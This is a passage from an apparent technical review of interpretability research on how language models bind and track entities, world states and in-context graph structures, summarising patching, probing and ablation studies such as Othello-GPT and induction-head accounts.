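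Two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern, and Qwen2.5-14B also showed it with three characters, objects and drinks. The researchers found signs of it in a more natural set of stories, but the directions that carried the pointer differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories. A model may therefore use the same procedure across different kinds of stories but encode its tags differently.

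A further lookback shows why it can be necessary to patch two places at once. Suppose the story adds that Carla cannot observe Bob's actions. The right answer to what Carla believes the bottle contains is then "unknown". If Carla can observe them, the answer is the drink in the bottle. The researchers copied vectors from the "can observe" version into the "cannot observe" version:

- Copying only the vectors of the sentences about who can observe whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23.
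- Copying only those of the question and the answer position changed it after layer 31.
- At layers 24 to 31 neither worked alone, but copying both together changed the answer.

This is probably because by layer 24 the model has placed an address in the earlier sentence and a pointer in the later tokens, so replacing only one creates a mismatch. Prakash and colleagues could not fully determine what this lookback retrieves.

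### Three ways to find the same word

A model can get every story with two or three facts right by tracking only "first" and "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to up to 20 groups and found that models also use two other kinds of pointer.

They patched the last token between two short texts. The original states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Its answer is "pie", from the second group. If a researcher copies the last token's vector from this text into the original just before the model retrieves its answer, the new answer reveals what the vector contained:

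| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the group in the list, "second" | jam |
| Lexical | The word in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word, "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The lexical mechanism, probably the one most people would expect, finds where the text mentions Ann and reads off what she loves. The reflexive mechanism is needed when the answer comes before the word used to look it up. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. The vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about the later word "tea", so a search for a name marked "tea" would find nothing. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" comes up in the question, a head retrieves the pointer, and a later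 head follows it back to "Tim". The same problem arises with "Box B contains the", since "peach" comes before "Box B" in the text.

An answer of "pie" might also mean that the copied vector already contained the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the original. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer, because the original text has no "cod" for it to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

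The balance between the mechanisms depends on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came first, the reflexive mechanism accounted for most of the retrieval that the positional mechanism did not, and when the answer came last, the lexical mechanism did. In the middle of a group of three, both the reflexive and lexical mechanisms contributed.

### Why the middle of a list is difficult

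With 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the rest came from nearby groups, as if the pointer had been roughly right. The positional mechanism did worse in the middle as the list got longer. The researchers found the same pattern across ten tasks and nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they ran all ten tasks on only two models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B and also found that order explained the model's behaviour well at the edges of the list but poorly in the middle.

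The 20 percent figure comes from patching, which makes the mechanisms point to different words. In ordinary text they all point to the same word, so the figure does not mean that models get 80 percent of such questions wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently gave the word that both pointed to.

To describe the mixture, they gave the candidate answer in each group $i$ a score:

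$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of only one group, by an amount that depends on that group's place in the list. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ also depends on place in the list, so the curve can spread over more neighbouring groups in the middle. The researchers fitted the weights to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B that covered all 8,000 combinations of the three groups, and tested the formula on combinations they had held back.

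The formula's probability distributions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. An exact positional pointer alone reached 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Leaving out the positional term lowered the formula's similarity to 0.67, and replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered it to 0.85. So order matters a good deal, but as an approximate signal.

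Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers an explanation for the blur. On this account, the vector at the end of a question is approximately a sum,

$$h(C, q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

where $c_C$ depends on the text and $a_p$ is an address for the $p$-th fact, the same in every text. Zhou used simple facts about who eats what, measured how the vector changes when the question switches from one person to another, and averaged this over many texts. The average should be the difference between two addresses. Zhou then added it to the vector in new texts with four facts and different names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the intended fact in 84 percent of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 36 percent. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

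The addresses are unevenly spaced. The first is the easiest to reach, and later ones are closer together, so a small error can move the vector from one fact's address to a neighbouring one. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that accuracy falls to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when two pairs' tags are close together. The close spacing also produces the near matches that softmax separates poorly.

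Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put unrelated filler sentences between the groups. Small amounts of filler changed little, but with 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism was weaker too. They suggest this may explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

Newer models may depend less on order. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same patching test on 22 models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the positional mechanism accounted for 65 percent of the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, compared with 22 percent in Gemma 4 2B. The difference varied with how the models encode position. Thirteen of the models rotate queries and keys according to position in every layer. The other nine vary the rotation between layers or leave it out of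 some. All thirteen relied more on the positional mechanism, relative to the other two, than any of the nine did.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that shared the same training settings. Removing the rotation from the layers that can read the whole text lowered the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. Models without the rotation in those layers were better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at distinguishing items with similar labels.

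### Tags as edges

Binding tags supply the part that Henderson left open, and they support the idea that a link can exist without any single vector storing it. The experiment on who can observe whom is the most direct evidence, because at layers 24 to 31 the information was in neither place alone. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located the order signal and the lexical signal in the space where heads compare queries with keys, where edges of this kind should form. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied how models revise a binding when something changes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, they found the signal in both queries and keys in Gemma models but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

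The tags also behave somewhat like variables in logic. The same tag can go with any name, and a tag from a text about fruit can work in one about capitals. But a symbolic graph also needs typed edges, which order tags alone don't provide. Zhou computed an address change using only sentences with "eats" and tested it on six relations. After rescaling, it performed within five percentage points of the change computed separately for each relation. The address therefore specifies which fact to read, whatever the relation. Other parts of the vector hold some information about roles. For sentences such as "Alice loves Bob", they reflected whether the question was about the person who loves or the person loved.

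The order tags mark the positions of facts, not objects. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When Zhou asked about the person in Carol's place, the vector was closer to the address of the second fact than to that of the third name in at least 96 percent of cases in each of three models. The box story can't show this difference because each fruit has only one fact. But if a story mentioned the peach in its second and fifth sentences, order tags alone would presumably give it two addresses, and something else would have to connect them.

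A model can make part of that connection by matching words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the queried word in the question to its earlier mention in the text. Accuracy fell to 6 percent when the answer came first in its group. When the answer came in the middle, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even if attention from the queried word to all the names and objects in the list was blocked, probably because the word alone is enough for a lexical search. These tasks test only the matching of a repeated word, which is easier than recognising one object under two descriptions.

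Networks without attention can also learn binding tags, so finding tags in a model is not in itself evidence for a graph built by attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences of two pairs of tokens followed by the first member of one pair, where the correct output was its partner. A transformer learned binding tags, and so did a network without attention that received the whole sequence as one long vector. In both, swapping the tags always changed the answer to the other partner. The variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design. With only five different tokens, swapping the tags worked in 23 percent of cases, while with larger vocabularies it worked in nearly all. Networks seem to develop tags because tags help with the task, and attention is one way to use them.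 These were small networks with short inputs of fixed length, so a network without attention might not do the same on texts of varying length.

The tags also make storage less spread out than the graph proposal suggests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that models gather information about a whole group on its last token. In the restaurant story, the vector at "coffee" contains the tags of the character, the container and the drink, so a later token that attends to "coffee" does not also have to attend to "Carla" and "cup". This is more like a set of separate records, one for each fact, than a web of links between objects. The scene is still spread over many tokens, but a single fact can be stored largely in one. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that several objects can even share a token.

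## What the vector at a single token contains

A model would not need a graph spread over many tokens if one token's vector contained the whole state. At the end of the box story, the vector at position 26 might record the contents of both boxes, and later layers would only have to read it. The best evidence for this kind of storage comes from small transformers trained on games and artificial sequences, where researchers can compute the correct state at every step.

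### A board that researchers can read and edit at one position

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc turns over any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, so a square can change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue game records with legal moves. The records list only the squares played, such as "C5", not the colours, flips or rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was still only 0.02 percent for a model trained without any game that opens with C5, about a quarter of the possibilities, so memorisation does not explain the result.

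Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the token vector at the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at layer 7, compared with 26 percent in an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the vector until the probe classified a chosen square as the other colour. If the model uses the board encoded in this vector, its predictions should then fit the edited board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case against that board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

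The edit left all earlier positions unchanged, which is strong evidence that the board represented at the last position matters. But Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth upwards. They explain that editing only one layer was unlikely to work because later layers still draw on information from before the edit. The last position therefore holds a representation of the board while still receiving information about the board from elsewhere.

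*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. The same direction in the vector therefore stands for black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, which a linear probe for black cannot correct for. Linear probes trained with "mine" and "yours" labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy, up from 75 percent. Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction in each layer changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors.

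*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much a probe could get from the moves alone, using a baseline that records who placed each disc but ignores flips. The baseline got 80 percent of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe got 74 percent in Garg's test, so it provided no evidence of a computed board. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe reached 99 percent, so the vector evidently contains the effects of the flips.

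Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot update the board move by move, as a human player would, because a 60-move game would need 60 layers and Othello-GPT has eight. Instead, heads in the first layer copy forward which squares players have used, and some heads read only the current player's moves or only the opponent's. The model seems to do part of the remaining computation with local rules. For example, one neuron responds when someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Unlike a symbolic rule that applies to any object, this rule does not carry over to other parts of the board.

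The model can also find legal moves without first computing the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel.

Othello also gives a model an unusually good reason to represent the whole board at once, because the legal moves at each step depend on discs all over it. Few words in a story depend on the contents of every box. But two tests in 2026 found that even small transformers encode facts they have no obvious need for when predicting the next token. The predictions for both tests were published before training. One test used paths through mazes, where the next step depends on the present cell and the goal but not on the starting cell. A probe for the starting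 cell was predicted to gain at most 0.10 in accuracy over an untrained network, but it gained 0.15. The other test used web server logs, and a probe for a running count of large responses, which the next entry supposedly did not depend on, gained 0.22 after a correction for position. Finding such a fact in a vector is therefore weak evidence of what the model uses it for.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

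The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, but a text often leaves the state uncertain, so a reader can only assign a probability to each possibility. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. Their example is a machine that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. Suppose someone starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or, half as likely, a random digit that happened to be 1. So the next symbol is a random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is another 1, that second 1 must be the random digit, and the reader knows exactly where the machine is in its cycle.

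In general, let the row vector $\eta$ list the probabilities of the machine's hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a machine in state $i$ writes $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the reader sees $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. A belief contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Before reading anything, and again after reading "10", one should expect 0 and 1 with equal probability. But after "10" the next digit cannot be the random one, and before reading anything it could be.

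Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text generated by a process with three hidden states. The text so far determines how probable each state is, and these sets of three probabilities, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the last layer's 64-number token vector to the correct probabilities, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which text and fitted the map again, it sent every vector to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

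A second process writes two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The last layer did not represent these beliefs properly, and the researchers could recover them only by combining the vectors from all layers. This is expected, because the last layer only has to produce the next digit and can drop everything else. Distances between the combined representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). A state held at one token position may therefore be spread across the vectors of several layers.

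The researchers tested whether the beliefs are present, not whether the network follows the updating rule, as they note in an earlier post about the work, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The network probably can't follow the rule literally, for the same reason that Othello-GPT can't revise its last board. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) instead describes attention as moving information from earlier positions to build the right belief.

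*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that a vector can store beliefs about many objects, each in its own set of directions, if the beliefs are independent. Ten objects in seven boxes can be arranged in $7^{10}$ ways, or about 282 million, but storing independent beliefs about them takes only 60 numbers. Each object needs six, since seven probabilities that sum to 1 have six free values. This scheme does not work for dependent facts. If a story says that the apple and the peach are in different boxes, A and B, but not which is in which, storing a separate 50 percent belief for each fruit would still allow both to be in Box A.

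Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while an added signal, invisible to the reader, pushed it in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. An ideal reader who knew how the text had been made would pick the right direction 76 percent of the time. A linear map from the new model's token vectors picked it 58 percent of the time and accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal reader's beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.49). A second model, trained on text whose signal could jump to any other direction, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first model's result therefore comes from recognising the current signal in recent words, and only the small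 remainder comes from knowing how the direction changes.

### Every prompt has its own vector

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2026) proves that a decoder-only transformer gives any two different prompts different vectors at their last token, with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The last vector therefore determines the whole prompt, and in that sense contains everything the prompt implies about the boxes.

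To prove this, take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the top-layer vector at the last token of $s$ when the model's weights are $\theta$, and consider the squared distance

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The parts of a transformer are real-analytic (very smooth) functions of the weights, so $h$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If one prompt has "peach" where the other has "pear", a head that puts nearly all its attention on that word separates them. Random weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. Training doesn't create one either, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a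 finite number of training steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, far above their threshold of one millionth.

But a vector can determine the state without being a usable record of it. The text of the box story also determines where the peach is, but a reader still has to work it out. The theorem also applies to an untrained network, which cannot answer any question about boxes. A story with two swaps and one of equal length with none should lead to the same answers, but the theorem guarantees that their last vectors differ. Some part of the two vectors may still represent the boxes in the same way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

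Recovering the prompt also takes far more computation than a layer can do. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues requires the vectors at every position of one layer. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until one produces the first vector, then does the same for each later token in turn, which is a search an attention head cannot perform. For 20-token prompts in GPT-2 small, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

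The theorem treats the numbers in a vector as infinitely precise, but real vectors have finite precision, which limits how many prompts they can distinguish. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits in total, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 262,000 takes 18 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 2,276 tokens than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. This hardly affects short stories, but a single vector cannot replace the cache for arbitrarily long texts.

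The theorem implies that a strong decoder can always work out where the peach is from the last vector alone, which makes the problem of powerful probes worse. The same difficulty affects tests that match a network's internal workings to an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A positive result is informative only if the decoder is limited, which is why the linear readout of the Othello board is stronger evidence than the nonlinear one.

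### Two characters in one vector

In large language models trained on ordinary text, the information a vector holds about several objects at once is less tidy than a board. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, one after another. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, and four sentences suggest the trait without naming it. The researchers took the token vectors at the full stops from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tried to read from each vector the trait of every character described so far.

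An ordinary probe would look for "patient" in the same direction at every position. Bogdan and Lindsey allowed for the possibility that a model encodes the trait differently once the text has moved on to someone else. Their multi-slot probe contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns which to use for which character:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(R_e^{\top}h_t\right), \qquad p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,W_k^{\top}h_t\right)$$

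Here $h_t$ is the vector at full stop $t$, and $p_{e,t}$ gives the predicted probabilities of the 15 traits for character $e$. The matrix $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, and $R_e$ determines how much weight each slot gets for that character. The main analysis used four slots.

The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Characters further back were much harder to read, except for the first in the list. Overall accuracy was 29.7 percent with one slot and 47.0 percent with two, close to the 46 percent that a probe would get by reading the current and previous characters perfectly and guessing the rest. Four slots reached 56.3 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose similarly from one slot to two. So the vector holds information about roughly two characters, with fragments about others.

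The two main slots, for the current and previous characters, read from different directions. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" are almost unrelated signals. The similarities between traits also differ between the slots (a correlation of 0.34), so the previous-character slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current-character slot. The different directions keep the two characters' traits from getting mixed up in one vector, which is the problem Henderson's separate vectors were meant to solve.

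Further experiments tested what Qwen3-32B does with the extra information. They used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", with six characters and 200 trials per experiment. Each experiment altered either Alice's own tokens or the information about Alice in Bob's tokens.

| Question | Does the model use what Bob's tokens hold about Alice? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes, mainly through the keys |
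| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | Yes, in the feed-forward blocks |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Hardly at all |
| What is the tall character's name? | Hardly at all |

For the question about order, an attention head uses the note "the previous character was Alice" to find Bob's tokens and reads the name there. For conflicts, the feed-forward blocks at Bob's tokens combine his trait with the stored trait of his predecessor. Adding the signal for an opposite trait at the input of these blocks made the model report a conflict, but adding it to the keys and values did not. In both cases the vector at one token stores part of a relation between two characters. This differs from Henderson's account, in which attention extracts relations by comparing vectors.

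For the direct questions, however, the model retrieved the trait from Alice's own tokens. A probe could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but patching those tokens had virtually no effect on whether the model reported a tall character.

Some sentences make it hard to give each fact its own token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" completes one fact about Alice and another about Bob, and so does "drinks". Bogdan and Lindsey tested 100 variations of this text with four questions each, such as what Bob prepares (drinks), and the models had to give the object as their next token. Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, also made frequent mistakes. A model could reach 75 percent accuracy by storing one fact on each object and guessing the other, so even that score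 would not show that it had stored both.

Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets them store the two facts at different names. The difficulty therefore seems to come from attaching both facts to one word. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered the original version correctly. They may keep two complete facts in one vector, or they may put one on "food" and the other on the full stop after it. The researchers could not look inside these models to check. A model that writes out intermediate steps could also avoid the problem by first restating each fact in its own sentence.

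### Information that is present but unused

A vector can contain information that the model does not use for most purposes, as Alice's trait at Bob's tokens clearly shows. It can even contain the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. In one task with competing variables, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final-layer vector, using only trials where the model chose the wrong candidate. The probe identified the correct candidate 74 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

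A model can answer wrongly even when the information needed for the right answer reaches its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1, and the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model picks it every time and is wrong half the time, even though the score for answer 1 is enough to identify the right answer.

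A model may also answer correctly without using the state that a probe finds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a language model sequences from a process with three hidden states. A linear probe could read the ideal belief about the hidden state almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. But when the researchers altered the model's vectors, the representation that most affected its output was based on short runs of recent symbols. Probes that read the contents of every box from one token may likewise find information that the model doesn't use.

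*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) distinguishes what can be decoded from a model's vectors from what the model uses, in a task where the right procedure is known. The model reads nested brackets of several kinds and has to close the most recent one still open. Linear probes could decode how many brackets were open, a measure of distance in the nested structure, and which bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions for the first two had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the open bracket made performance collapse. The model got its answer by attending to that one earlier token, even though its vector also contained a summary of the nesting.

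## Whether a model forms a map of a graph it has only read about

The most direct test for an implicit graph is to give a model text generated from a graph, without describing the graph's shape, and then look for that shape in the model's vectors. Park, Lee and colleagues ran this test in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) and found the shape. Researchers disagree about whether the model works out the graph or only copies word pairs it has already seen.

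### A grid that appears in the vectors

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on it, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and listed the words along the way. The model is given only this list and has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. Because the placement is random, the words' meanings don't help the model work out which words are neighbours.

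The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers saw similar results in its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.2 1B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each word, they averaged its token vectors over the latest 50 tokens of the walk. They plotted the averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. With walks of about 1,400 tokens, the plot for layer 26 showed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbouring words next to each other.

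The words' usual meanings sometimes remained dominant. When the researchers arranged the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order, the two strongest directions in the model's representations still showed the normal order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

To measure the fit without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

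Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbours have similar vectors. For example, a graph might have three words in a row, apple–bird–car, and each vector might be a single number. If apple is at 0, bird at 1 and car at 2, both pairs of neighbours have squared distance 1. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the energy is 4. If bird and car swap values, the squared distances are 4 and 1, and the energy is 10.

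The energy would be zero if all three words had the same vector, so a low value alone doesn't show that the model has formed a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, including those that aren't neighbours. The correct order then scores 4/12, or 0.33, and the wrong order scores 10/12, or 0.83.

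As the walk got longer, the energy in Llama fell. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours, rose slowly and then suddenly much faster. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

They also considered whether the model merely repeats a neighbour it has already seen. If each word were an independent draw from $n$ words, the chance that the current word had already appeared among the last $l$ would be $1 - ((n-1)/n)^l$. For a grid of 25 words, that is 87 percent after 50 tokens. Llama's accuracy followed neither this curve nor a similar one that requires two earlier appearances. But this rules out only a model that copies perfectly after one or two appearances, and copying may become reliable more gradually.

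To test whether the map affects the model's answer, Park and colleagues shifted the last word's vector so that its position in the two-dimensional plot matched another word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, up from 17 percent without the shift. Adjusting a third dimension raised this to 68 percent. The map, or something stored along the same directions, therefore affects the answer, though the researchers describe the causal link as incomplete.

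### Copying without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation based on induction heads. At each position, a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer stores the preceding word. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to a position marked as following "apple" and copies the word there, such as "bird", into the prediction.

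Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so every word copied this way is a valid move. The mechanism needs no information about the grid, and *What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out that it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean either. Arditi used repeated strings of random tokens to find the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that copy this way, then switched them off during the grid task.

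| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy | Grid visible in the plot? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. Without the induction heads, the model performed poorly even though the grid was still there, so the map is not enough for the task.

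Arditi suggests that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. The row of three words shows how this could work. Give apple, bird and car unrelated vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, of length 1 and at right angles, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. Then add to each the average of its neighbours:

$$a' = a + b, \qquad b' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad c' = c + b$$

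The squared distance between neighbours is now 0.5, while the squared distance between apple and car is still 2. Since $b'$ lies exactly halfway between $a'$ and $c'$, the vectors form a row, although no step used the row as a whole. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear four-by-four grid.

This doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) gives part of an answer. It proves that in a simplified transformer, each word's vectors converge to a single vector, with an error bound at position $k$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Each layer averages these vectors over related words, which gradually draws neighbours together. The proof assumes a certain attention pattern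 instead of deriving it. In real models, that pattern accounted for more than 70 percent of attention connections.

Even if the map is a by-product, the model could still use it. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three dimensions that best captured the map across ten walks on one grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random dimensions made no difference. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent. Switching off those heads and removing the map dimensions reduced it to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance.

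So the model uses those dimensions, but perhaps not as a map. Arditi found that these dimensions also reflect the preceding word. For example, the vector at "math" lies closer to "plane" in the plot when "plane" came just before it. Removing them may therefore also remove information that the copying mechanism needs.

### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama 3.1 8B walks on two graphs, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. They alternated between the graphs in 100-token stretches and varied the proportion from each.

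The model needed more text to settle on the grid than on the ring. The researchers take this as evidence of inference, because a model that weighs whole structures should be slower to accept the more complex one, whereas a model that copies should treat all transitions alike. But the grid also has more transitions to copy (48 compared with 32, counting both directions), so the result is not decisive.

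In another test, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words and had equal shares of the text. PCA recovered the grid along some directions and the ring along others perpendicular to them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have blended the two. The separation favours inference, though the right angles are little evidence in themselves because PCA always produces perpendicular directions. However, the normalised energy they measured rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew, when a better map should have lowered it.

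The causal tests used 200 pairs of 1,400-token texts. Each pair had one text from each graph, and both texts ended with the same word. The tests copied the last word's vector from one text into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the neighbours in the first text's graph. A score of 1 means the preference transferred completely. The tests also covered neighbours whose link to the last word never occurred in the receiving text. A positive score for these neighbours means the model favoured them over the neighbours in the receiving text's own graph.

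| Layer | Transfer of the preference | Score for links missing from the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete transfer at layer 30 is compatible with both explanations, because a vector so close to the output presumably contains the prediction itself, however the model reached it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the last column as evidence against pure copying, but the copied vector comes from a text that almost certainly contained the missing links. A 1,400-token walk on the grid makes each of the 48 transitions about 29 times on average, so an induction head could have copied them there.

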